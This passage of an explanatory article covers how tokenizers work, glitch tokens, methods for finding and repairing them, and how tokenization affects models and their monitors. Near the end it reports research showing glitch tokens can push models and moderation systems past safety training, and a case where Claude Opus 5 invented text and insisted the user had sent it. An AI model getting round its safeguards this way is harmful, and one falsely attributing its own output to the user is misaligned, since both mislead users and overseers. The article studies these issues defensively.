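# What tokenization hides from language models and their monitors

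## How a tokenizer turns text into a model's input

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The network works only with numbers, so a fixed program called the tokenizer converts text into numbers for the model and converts the model's output back into text. The tokenizer cuts text into chunks called tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few bytes, and replaces each token with its number in a long list called the vocabulary.

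Tokenization usually goes unnoticed, but its effects can show up when models misspell words, fail to reverse a string, or make mistakes in simple sums. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, trace much of this behavior to tokenization rather than to the network. Tokenization also matters for safety because companies use separate systems, called monitors, to read a model's inputs and outputs and flag problems, and a monitor may split the same text into different chunks from the model it monitors.

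### From characters to numbers

This section uses as its example the text "Hello, world" and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a public tokenizer. A computer stores text as characters, and Unicode, the international standard for writing systems, gives each character a number, such as 72 for "H" and 101 for "e". A model could in principle take these numbers directly, but Karpathy and Turgutlu argue against it because Unicode has about 150,000 characters and keeps changing.

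The usual route goes through UTF-8, an encoding that writes each character as one to four bytes, where a byte is a number from 0 to 255. "Hello, world" becomes twelve bytes:

72 101 108 108 111 44 32 119 111 114 108 100

English letters take one byte each. The Korean syllable 안, number 50504 in Unicode, takes three: 236, 149 and 136. Text in any script can therefore be written as a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values. These sequences can be longer than the original text. In one of Karpathy and Turgutlu's examples, a paragraph of 533 characters, including some emoji, came to 608 bytes. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, relates each position to all the earlier ones, so long sequences take a lot of computation. Tokenizers shorten them by grouping bytes into larger chunks.

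Before grouping anything, the tokenizer makes rough cuts in the text that no token may cross. *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) describes the order of steps in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library. The program first sets aside special tokens, such as the marker for the end of a document. It then uses a text-matching pattern to split the rest into something like words, and finally looks for larger chunks inside each piece. GPT-2's pattern splits "Hello, world" into "Hello", "," and " world", with the space attached to the word after it. The splitting rules also affect numbers. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?*, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so it cuts 1000000 into 100, 000 and 0. The same digit chunk can then stand for thousands in one number and tens of thousands in another.

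The tokenizer joins the bytes within each piece according to a list of merges, which the next part works through by hand. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Hello" into 15496, the comma into 11 and " world" into 995.

In the last step, the model looks up each token's number in a table. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one for each vocabulary entry, and the model uses the number 995 only to pick out a row. That row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an embedding holds hundreds to thousands of numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. This is why the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" are close together even though their token numbers are unrelated.

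Neither the number 995 nor the untrained row contains the letters w, o, r, l, d. This matters when the final "d" is removed from the text. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer turns "Hello, worl" into 15496, 11, 476, 75, replacing the token " world" with " wor" and "l". A person sees that one letter is missing and supplies it, but GPT-2's most likely continuation produced "Hello, worlwide".

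### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Most current models get their list of merges from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress files. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to translation, where a fixed list of whole words kept running into words it did not contain. A tokenizer with a plain word list has to replace those words with a placeholder for "unknown". Slides from a University of Washington course illustrate this with the sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way", in which the placeholder replaces "Milky". *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) describes BPE as the de facto standard. The slides call it the "universal method for learning subword tokenizers today", which is a little strong, since alternatives such as WordPiece and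 Unigram exist.

The method is simple enough to do on paper. Sennrich and colleagues use a tiny training text with four distinct words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. They also add a mark at the end of each word, which this example leaves out. The starting vocabulary is the text's ten letters, numbered in order of appearance: l 0, o 1, w 2, e 3, r 4, n 5, s 6, t 7, i 8, d 9.

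The algorithm then counts every pair of neighbors, weighting each word by how often it occurs. The pair "we" has a count of 8, two from "lower" and six from "newest". The pairs "es" and "st" have 9 each, from "newest" and "widest". When pairs tie, the algorithm takes the one that appeared first, here "es". It adds "es" to the vocabulary as number 10, replaces every adjacent "e" and "s" pair with the new token, and counts again.

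| Merge | Pair | Count | New token | The four words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es (10) | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est (11) | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo (12) | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low (13) | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne (14) | low, low·e·r, ne·w·est, w·i·d·est |
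| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new (15) | low, low·e·r, new·est, w·i·d·est |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest (16) | low, low·e·r, newest, w·i·d·est |

Each merge changes the pair counts used to choose the next one. The pair "we" started with 8 occurrences, more than "lo", but the first merge combined the second "e" of "newest" with the "s" after it, which left "we" with only 2. The designer chooses when to stop merging. Starting from ten letters, seven merges give a vocabulary of 17 entries. GPT-2's vocabulary has 256 bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and one special marker.

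To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest" does not occur in the training text. Its letters l·o·w·e·s·t become l·o·w·es·t, then l·o·w·est, then lo·w·est, then low·est. No further merge applies, so the model would receive the token IDs 13 and 11.

That split happens to match English grammar, but the algorithm only counts pairs. "Lower", which did occur in the training text, is split into low·e·r because "er" was too rare to be merged. "West" becomes 2, 11 and its anagram "stew" becomes 6, 7, 3, 2, so the two words share only one number.

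The table also shows that merging can leave unused entries in the vocabulary. After the last merge, no word in the training text uses "es", "lo", "ne" or "new", but all four remain. Sennrich and colleagues noticed the same thing with "safeguar", which ended up appearing only inside "safeguard". Entries that ordinary text rarely produces are one source of glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model handles wrongly.

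### One text, many token sequences

Decoding needs no merges at all. The tokenizer looks up each number and joins the chunks, so 13, 11 gives "low" plus "est". Write E for encoding and D for decoding. Then for every text x,

D(E(x)) = x.

OpenAI describes BPE in tiktoken's documentation as "reversible and lossless" and says it works on any text, even text unlike the tokenizer's training data. This is possible because the tokenizer starts from bytes, so a character too rare to have its own vocabulary entry is split into several tokens, each holding a fragment of it. Some tokenizers, however, first normalize text, meaning that they rewrite it into a standard form, and they can then restore only the rewritten version.

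Tokenization preserves spelling, so anyone with the vocabulary list can convert the numbers 13 and 11 back into "lowest". But only the tokenizer uses that list. The model receives rows 13 and 11 of its embedding table, and it can learn about the letters those rows represent only from patterns in its training text.

Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the resulting text may not return the original sequence, because many sequences decode to the same text. With the toy vocabulary there are three ways to write "low" (low, lo·w, l·o·w) and three ways to write "est" (est, es·t, e·s·t), which makes nine for "lowest". The tokenizer always produces 13, 11, which is the canonical tokenization of the word. The other eight are non-canonical. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines a non-canonical tokenization as any sequence in T(x),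 the set of all token sequences that decode to x, except the canonical one.

The set of possible tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. If "lowest" is written ten times in a row, the nine options for each word multiply to 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. Real vocabularies offer more choices per letter. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary, and more than 10²⁶⁷ for the paper's own abstract. A program can easily count tokenizations by adding up the paths through a diagram of all the possible cuts. But Geh and colleagues proved that finding the tokenization to which a model gives the highest probability is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for doing it.

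Strictly speaking, then, the probability that a model produces a text x is a sum over the whole set:

p(x) = Σ p(t), for all t in T(x).

The canonical sequence usually accounts for nearly all of a text's probability, as expected when training text contains almost nothing else. Vieira and colleagues examined all the ways GPT-2 could produce a text that begins "Hello, worl" and found that the canonical tokens for "Hello, world" had 98.2% of the probability. The sequence 28254, 78, 11, 995, which spells the same text as "Hell", "o", "," and " world", had about 0.002%. In one exception, Geh and colleagues found that Gemma, a Google model, gave "tongueless" a slightly higher probability as "tongue" plus "less" (0.518) than in its own tokenizer's split (0.474), which cuts through the middle of "tongue". The tokenizer determines how input text is split, but a model can also generate non-canonical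 sequences. Geh and colleagues found that this became more common the longer the models wrote, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

An extra space at the end of a prompt can lead a model into an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. Given "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 assigned probability 0.98 to " one" as the next token, correctly continuing the proverb. Vieira and colleagues then added a space at the end of the prompt. The space became a separate token, so the proverb could continue only with "one" without its leading space, a combination that never occurs in the canonical tokenization. The probability fell to 5 in 10 million, and GPT-2 continued with "ills of the world". Researchers have since deliberately changed how whole prompts are split into tokens to test how much of a model's ability remains.

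### A vocabulary older than its model

Developers usually run the merge algorithm on a body of text first, freeze the resulting tokenizer, and then train the model on text it has split. Changing the vocabulary later is difficult because each embedding belongs to one entry. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) observe in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that a new vocabulary would typically mean discarding the early training. New models therefore often reuse an old vocabulary without close inspection. Alqahtani and colleagues also complain that many developers inherit tokenizers that someone else fitted to different data or different languages.

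The vocabulary therefore reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Zimmerman and colleagues found advertising for lotteries and pornographic videos among the longest Chinese entries in the vocabulary of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with about 200,000 tokens. A phrase that long becomes a single token only if it appears very often, so the tokenizer's text must have contained a good deal of spam. Zimmerman and colleagues think the model's training text probably did too, but the vocabulary isn't enough to confirm this. If the two collections differ, the model may get hardly any training on some entries.

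Models from different makers mostly have different vocabularies. Barolo puts the typical vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and shows several models splitting the word "strawberry" in different ways. Token ID 995 stands for " world" in GPT-2's vocabulary and for something unrelated in others. A claim that a model cannot tell two texts apart is therefore specific to that model and its tokenizer.

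### The comparison with a sense organ

Zimmerman and colleagues call tokens the "eye" of today's language models, and tokenization a "sensory and epistemic layer" through which information becomes accessible. The comparison makes a claim about structure. A fixed stage at the front of the system converts what arrives from outside into internal signals, everything later works on those signals, and so the design of the front stage affects which differences are easy to pick up and which are hard. One can test this on a model much as one tests it on an animal, by varying the stimulus and recording the response. (Biologists have a word, *Umwelt*, for the world as a particular animal's senses present it.)

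Zimmerman and colleagues asked ChatGPT about "besperple", an archaic word that means something like "bespatter". ChatGPT split the word into "bes" and "perple" and invented a meaning for each part, but the real prefix is "be-". A public tokenizer tool also split the word after "bes", so the wrong explanation matched the token boundary. This is a single conversation, which they present as anecdotal, but the error is the kind that the comparison predicts.

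*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats tokenization as the counterpart of human perception, but stresses that perception actively organizes a scene into objects, agents and threats, while tokenization only maps strings to numbers. That seems right, and it suggests comparing the tokenizer with the receptor cells of an eye rather than with seeing as a whole. But receptors discard information, whereas a lossless tokenizer keeps all of it. Two physically different lights, for example, can excite the human eye in exactly the same way, and no later stage of processing can tell them apart. A lossless tokenizer can still make the letters of a word hard to get at, so "obscuring", the word Zimmerman and colleagues use in their abstract, describes the effect better than "blindness".

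The comparison also doesn't imply anything about experience. We can describe what an eye responds to without saying what seeing is like for its owner, and we can describe a tokenizer in the same way. Zimmerman and colleagues write freely of what models "perceive", but they also cite Thomas Nagel's essay on bats, the standard reference for the view that we can't learn what another creature's experience is like from such descriptions.

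A model has a blind spot, as the term is used here, when it ignores a difference that matters to people. The term describes only the symptom. Suppose a model answers "five" when someone asks how many letters "lowest" has. The fault lies in the input if a word-list tokenizer replaced "lowest" with the placeholder for "unknown", because the answer was then lost before the model began and no amount of training could bring it back. The fault lies in learning if the model received the numbers 13 and 11, which completely determine the spelling, but never learned that 11 stands for three letters. It lies in use if the model spells "lowest" correctly when asked to but still says five. These faults call for different repairs: another tokenizer, different training, or another way of posing the question. The line between input and learning is less sharp than it looks, because a lossless tokenizer always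 delivers the letters in some form, and whether that form is usable depends on how much a model can reasonably learn.

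## Glitch tokens, from SolidGoldMagikarp to GPT-5

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) discovered the first glitch tokens by accident at the start of 2023. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, they were trying to find prompts that would make a language model produce a chosen word. Their search moved through the model's embedding space, so they grouped the embeddings with k-means to see how that space was organized. K-means places a set number of centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centers stop moving.

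Many of the groups contained related words. To see what a group was about, the pair looked up the token nearest to its center, and kept getting the same few strings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". These strings were unrelated to the groups and usually weren't members of them. Many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokenizer, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth-closest token to that average. The pair had first guessed, wrongly, that the strings had unusually small embeddings.

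### Strings that models could not repeat

Web searches explained little about the strings, so Rumbelow and Watkins tried them on ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". For a more controlled test, they sent twelve versions of the request to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3, at temperature 0. The model answered "You're a jerk." when asked to repeat "StreamerBot". For other strings, it said it couldn't hear, gave back a different glitch token, or spelled out an unrelated word. Some prompts even produced different answers on different runs, although a model at temperature 0 should always pick its most likely next token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that no token was clearly the most likely, so tiny rounding errors decided which one the model picked.

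They then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It repeated the vast majority, leaving a few thousand that they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of these, but the pair classed 241 of them as "merely confused". It turned "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "bsite" into "website", so it had evidently learned which words these fragments belong to and just failed to produce them alone. The remaining 133 or so were the "truly weird" tokens, which made the models stall, hallucinate or turn abusive. A pass-or-fail repetition test doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, which has made later counts of glitch tokens hard to interpret.

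### Where the strings came from

In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), the same two researchers traced most of the strings to their sources. Several were the names of Reddit users who posted in r/counting, a forum whose members count upward together, one number per post. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) reports that one member, davidjl123, made 163,477 posts there. Names that appeared beside hundreds of thousands of numbers were frequent enough to get their own tokens. Other strings came from the logs of computer games such as Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, and from the backend of an online shop. The Japanese word for "thirty-one" probably came from a mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons, which once ran a promotion with the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins.

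The merges are still visible in the token numbers. In GPT-2's vocabulary, "reportprint" is number 30897, "embedreportprint" is 30898, "cloneembedreportprint" is 30899 and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" is 30906. The shorter strings are left over from merging, like "new" in the previous section's toy vocabulary.

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed that the tokenizer was built from a raw scrape of the web, while the models were trained on a more carefully selected collection without the counting threads and game logs. Training would then have barely changed the embeddings of some tokens. This is less certain for GPT-2 itself, because OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 mentions no separate collection of text for the tokenizer. *Glitch Token Catalog* lists how many of 20,610 files of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, contain each token. The rarest tokens overlap heavily with the known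 glitch tokens, but this is consistent with glitch tokens being either very rare in GPT-2's training text or absent from it. Land and Bartolo (2024) tested many models with a stricter method in *Fishing for Magikarp*, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The gap between vocabulary and training text is clearest in models like GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text.

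### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Running every token through a model is slow, and it can't distinguish a token the model never learned from one it tends not to repeat. Land and Bartolo instead look for the cause, under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in the training text. Their method first examines the tokenizer, then the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and only then prompts the model.

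The tokenizer check decodes each vocabulary entry into text and encodes that text again. If the result is a different token sequence, the entry is unreachable. Suppose someone adds "lowes" to the toy vocabulary by hand, without a merge rule for it. The token decodes to "lowes", but that text encodes as "low" and "es", so no text can produce the token. More than 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models were unreachable in this way. Land and Bartolo set unreachable entries aside, along with entries that hold only part of a character.

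Next come the weights. Training adjusts an input embedding only when its token occurs in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step to keep them from growing too large. An embedding that gets no other adjustment simply fades. If each step removes a fraction c of its length, then after n steps

‖e‖ = (1 − c)ⁿ ‖e₀‖,

where ‖e‖, the norm, is the length of the embedding as a vector and ‖e₀‖ is its length at the start. With c at one hundred-thousandth, 500,000 steps leave less than 1% of the original length. Small embeddings are therefore suspects. The clue is missing in a model such as the first version of OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers used no weight decay.

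It also fails in models that use one table both to read tokens and to score candidates for the next token. There every row changes at every step, because training lowers the scores of all the tokens that were not the right continuation. But a token that is never the right continuation gets pushed the same way each time, so unused rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average some rows that they know to be unused, such as placeholders, into a reference vector u. They then compute for each row e the cosine distance

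1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖),

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Rows close to the reference are the suspects.

The final step puts the most suspicious 2% of tokens into repetitive prompts that make any normal token very likely to come next. A token counts as confirmed if the model gives it less than 1% probability on every prompt. This confirmed 67 of 999 candidates in GPT-2 XL, 20 of 639 in Llama 2 7B, 556 of 2,540 in Llama 3 8B, and 3,161 of 5,117 in Google's Gemma 2B. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

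A later version of OLMo allowed a check of how much the 2% cutoff misses, because its training text is public. Prompting on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 glitch tokens, of which the shortlist had already caught 175. The embedding measures also tracked how often each token had occurred in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. This is good evidence that the method finds the tokens it is meant to find, at least in models built like OLMo.

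Comparing OLMo with GPT-NeoX comes close to an experiment on what causes glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX, an open model, has a tokenizer built from its own training text. OLMo borrowed that tokenizer and kept nearly the same vocabulary, but was trained on different text. GPT-NeoX has 10 confirmed glitch tokens, while OLMo has more than 170.

A string can enter a tokenizer's vocabulary without being common across the web. Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to single documents in its public collection of tokenizer text. One document, which demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be, repeated the same run of mock Latin. Land and Bartolo suggest capping how much any one document can add to a pair's count.

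Tokens that hold only part of a character need separate treatment. For instance, merging can create a token that holds two of the three bytes of the Korean syllable 안. Such a token doesn't correspond to any text one could put in a prompt, so the automatic check skips it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how unlikely pairs of these incomplete tokens expose weaknesses in byte-level tokenizers.

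Researchers can't inspect a closed model's weights, but they can still find candidate glitch tokens if its tokenizer is published or shared with an open model. Land and Bartolo found that all of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same vocabulary. Some strings from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which appears to have a new tokenizer. Glitch tokens can also hint at which earlier model a model was built from. Mistral's "medium" model mishandled strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which is consistent with rumors that Mistral had built it from Llama 2.

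### What gpt-oss gave away about GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with public weights. It has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so anyone could now use its embeddings to look for tokens that OpenAI's closed models handle badly. Such tokens are easy to find. For example, when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". GPT-5 had probably learned something about the token's meaning, but not enough to reproduce it.

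About 936 tokens in gpt-oss have very small embeddings, with norms around 2. As Land and Bartolo's reasoning would predict, nearly all are reserved special tokens or single bytes, including bytes 245 to 255, which never occur in valid UTF-8. The exception is token 20373, which consists of the bytes 190, 179, 233, 151 and 168. With byte 230 in front, these bytes spell 澳门, the Chinese name of Macau. The token is most likely left over from the merges that built 澳门, and ordinary text would hardly ever produce it because its bytes would rarely appear without byte 230 before them.

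The strange tokens that ordinary text does produce have large embeddings. The non-English tokens with the largest embeddings include words in Abkhaz, Gujarati and Thai, and many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites, such as "winning the lottery every day". A search for small embeddings would have missed them all. Nobody has a settled explanation for why these embeddings are so large. If the tokens had never occurred in training, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings like those of the other 936, but an embedding's norm depends on several things, including how OpenAI set up the weight decay, which outsiders don't know.

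GPT-5's behavior is a better indication of what it learned. In one test, models from the GPT-5 and gpt-oss families were asked four times to translate each of the 50 Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings and name its language. Claude 4, an Anthropic model used as a control, was right every time, so the phrases themselves are readable. The OpenAI models recognized some of the tokens but failed on many others. For example, GPT-5 could tell that a token meaning "watch explicit videos for free" was Chinese and had to do with watching something, and it could list some of the characters.

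A model can hardly translate a token that never appeared in its training text, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the phrase was there. The spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary alone could not establish this. Correct answers don't prove that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on pornographic sites, because the phrases also appear on the code-sharing site GitHub, both in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block. Tokens with more search hits on GitHub were more likely to get correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 would be a perfect match). GitHub may have been a source, or phrases common on GitHub may just be common everywhere.

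### How many glitch tokens a model has

The large embeddings in gpt-oss are a reason to search by behavior instead. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that leave the model unsure what to say. They ask the model to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction,

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v), for all v in the vocabulary,

where P(v) is the probability it gives to v as the next token. The entropy is near 0 when the model is confident and high when many continuations look about equally good. Computing it for every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one token, takes its 32 nearest neighbors in embedding space, estimates their entropies from the slope of H at the starting point, and tests the eight most promising. The most uncertain of the eight becomes the next starting point.

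GlitchMiner counts a token as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts. Across ten models, the first 2,000 tokens it checked contained 980 glitch tokens on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking under the same test. The improvement is modest, and the older ranking did better on one of the ten models.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition. It counts a token as a glitch if a model fails any of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it with hyphens between the letters, or giving its length. Across seven models with three vocabularies, 7,895 of 182,517 tokens (4.3%) met this definition. In one case, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 talked about curry when asked about the game studio "TheNitrome", written without a space, but gave a sensible answer when the space was included.

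*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three tasks to every vocabulary entry of ten open models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. On average, a model failed at least one task on 14.88% of its tokens, with a range from 11.9% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% for Mistral 7B. Taken at face value, these results mean that about one token in seven is faulty and that the problem has grown greatly since 2024.

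Most of that growth comes from the definition. The table sets out what several studies count and what they found in similar models.

| Study | A token counts if | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | it is among the 2% most suspicious and gets under 1% probability on every prompt | 20 | 53 | 556 |
| Wu and colleagues | the model can't repeat it in any of three prompts (first 2,000 tokens checked) | 532 | 302 | 1,164 |
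| Fan, Li and Li (2026) | the model fails one repetition prompt | 4,743 | 1,020 | not given |
| Tang and colleagues, repetition only | the model fails one repetition prompt | not tested | 3,058 | 11,733 |
| Tang and colleagues, all tests | the model fails at repetition, spelling or length | not tested | 6,240 | 22,026 |

The model versions differ somewhat (the last two rows use an older Mistral 7B than the others), but not nearly enough to explain a range from 20 to 4,743 for Llama 2. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that a model is almost incapable of producing. A test that requires only one wrong answer is much easier to meet, especially when the model has two or three chances to give one. GlitchPatch also includes the incomplete-byte tokens that the earlier studies left out, so its rates can't be compared with the older ones to show a trend. When the test stays the same, the trend may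 even be downward. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) counts 2,539 glitch tokens in the first version of Mistral 7B and 1,020 in the third.

The length test is the hardest to interpret. Between 15% and 29% of the tokens that GlitchPatch flags fail only this test, meaning that the model can repeat and spell them but miscounts their letters. Tang and colleagues argue that this isn't just a general weakness at counting, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes. But a model that counts short strings well and long ones badly would produce the same pattern, even if nothing were wrong with particular tokens. Without the length and spelling tests, between 7% and 10% of each vocabulary is still flagged. Many of those tokens may be fragments like "ignty", which the model understands but doesn't repeat alone.

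The term "glitch token" hides a difference when it covers both failures of learning and failures of use, two of the three explanations in the previous section. A true glitch token is a failure of learning, because training gave the model too little chance to learn what the token stands for. If the model spells a token correctly but then miscounts its characters, it has failed to use what it learned.

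### Repairing a token without retraining the model

If too little training causes glitch tokens, more training should help. Fan and colleagues add small trainable branches to some later layers of a model and switch them on only when the input contains a known glitch token. After the branches were trained on correct answers, five models repeated an average of 86.88% of their former glitch tokens. But the training examples use the same prompt as the detection test, so it's unclear how far the repair carries over to other requests.

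GlitchPatch changes how text is tokenized and leaves the model unchanged. Every multi-letter token can be split into smaller tokens, and models can often process these non-canonical sequences. An obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the text as smaller tokens that the model can process.

Removing a glitch token by deleting its merge rule backfires, as the merge table in the previous section shows. Suppose "new" (15) is a glitch token there, which is plausible because it never stands alone in the training text. Deleting the rule "ne + w" makes the tokenizer write "new" as 14 and 2, as intended. But the tokenizer also builds "newest" (16) by joining "new" and "est". Without "new", the model receives this common word as "ne", "w" and "est" instead of as a single well-trained token.

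This happens in Qwen3.8-27B with the glitch token "rastructure". The tokenizer forms it as an intermediate step in building "Infrastructure", which the model handles normally. Without the rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" breaks into three tokens and fails the tests. When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, they repaired about 37% of them, or roughly 8,100 tokens. But they also broke almost 10% of the normal tokens, or about 10,300, so the share of faulty tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B it rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

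GlitchPatch therefore keeps every merge rule and makes its substitutions after the tokenizer has finished. In the toy example, it would replace every 15 with 14 and 2 and leave 16 unchanged. "Infrastructure" stays whole, and "rastructure" is split into new pieces only when it appears by itself. The paper reports zero newly broken tokens because the method never changes a normal token's number and so can't break one in this test.

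Choosing the pieces takes more work. For each glitch token the program lists the ways to build the same bytes out of normal tokens, ranks them by a quick estimate, and tries the best eight on the model. A candidate must first pass one test each of repetition, spelling and length. It then gets a score from twelve further questions:

U = (questions fixed) / 12 − 2 × (questions broken) / (questions passed before) − 0.02 × (tokens added) / 8

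Suppose the model answered 4 of the 12 questions correctly with the original token. A replacement that uses three tokens instead of one, fixes seven answers and breaks none scores 7/12 − 0 − 0.005, or about 0.58. If it also breaks one of the four correct answers, its score drops by 0.5 to about 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. The highest-scoring replacement must then pass a test on four more questions that weren't used to choose it. If it fails, the original token stays.

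These substitutions cut the average failure rate across the ten models from 14.88% to 2.27% and made 85.10% of glitch tokens normal. Tang and colleagues tried splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes in three models, but this repaired only about half of them, so the choice of pieces matters. Substitution can't repair about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, because no sequence of normal tokens spells them.

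The repair also helps identify the cause. It changes neither the model's weights nor the text, so if the model can then repeat and spell a string that it couldn't before, the fault must have been in how it handled that one token rather than in its general ability to repeat and spell. One of GlitchPatch's examples is "fortawesome". A model that was asked about it described a game of building forts, but with a space before "awesome" it correctly described a library of icons. The substitution restored the relevant answer without changing the text.

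The repair helps less outside the detection tests. On tasks such as copying a sentence or completing code that contained a glitch token, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong. On four standard benchmarks the repair made almost no difference, since only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. For most users these tokens are a rare nuisance. They matter more to someone whose product name or database field is one, and to anyone worried about deliberate misuse.

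### Glitch tokens and unsafe output

In August 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues showed in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that glitch tokens can lead models to produce unsafe output despite their safety training, and that the problem extends to commercial models and moderation systems. They reported their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They also introduced GlitchQuiz, the set of tests that GlitchPatch later used, and GlitchEdit, a repair that changes the embeddings of glitch tokens without retraining the model. GlitchEdit cut the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%.

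GlitchPatch, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, reports a very different starting rate of unsafe output, only 23.4% for the unrepaired models in its safety test. The rate fell to 6.1% with GlitchPatch and to 8.8% with GlitchEdit. The paper says it follows the earlier procedure and doesn't explain why the starting rates differ.

The most likely reason is the choice of tokens. GlitchPatch drew them at random from all those that failed any of the three tests, including tokens that the model merely miscounts. There is little reason to expect those to disturb a model's safety training, and they lower the average. A random draw is very unlikely to produce a rate above 96%, so the earlier figure probably comes from tokens or conditions with a much stronger effect. The model matters too, since the rate ranged from 17.3% to 30.9% across the three that GlitchPatch tested. If this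 explanation is right, 23.4% is the better estimate for a randomly chosen glitch token and 96.36% is closer to a worst case, though neither figure describes ordinary use.

### The Opus 5 prompt

Evidence of glitch tokens in the newest closed models is much weaker. GlitchPatch names GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as models that still have them. For GPT-6 it cites a user's report of an endless repetition loop, which could have other causes. For Opus 5 it cites *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post from July 2026 that is not about glitch tokens.

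The post describes a short prompt that refers to text below it but includes none. Opus 5 often wrote the missing text itself, sometimes a whole conversation between a user and an assistant, and when asked later insisted that the user had sent it. The post's eventual explanation is that Opus 5 was behaving like a base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant and simply continues whatever text it gets. This explanation replaced an initial suspicion that other people's prompts had leaked.

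Tokenization may have played some part, since several readers could reproduce the effect only with a particular form of dash. But nobody in the discussion identified a token that Opus 5 can't repeat or spell. The effect also persisted when the wording changed, and Opus 5 wrote either a story or a weak mathematical proof, depending on which the user had promised in the prompt. A faulty vocabulary entry should cause errors wherever it appears, and removing it should stop them. Here the trigger seems to be that the prompt looks unfinished.

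## Counting the letters in "strawberry"

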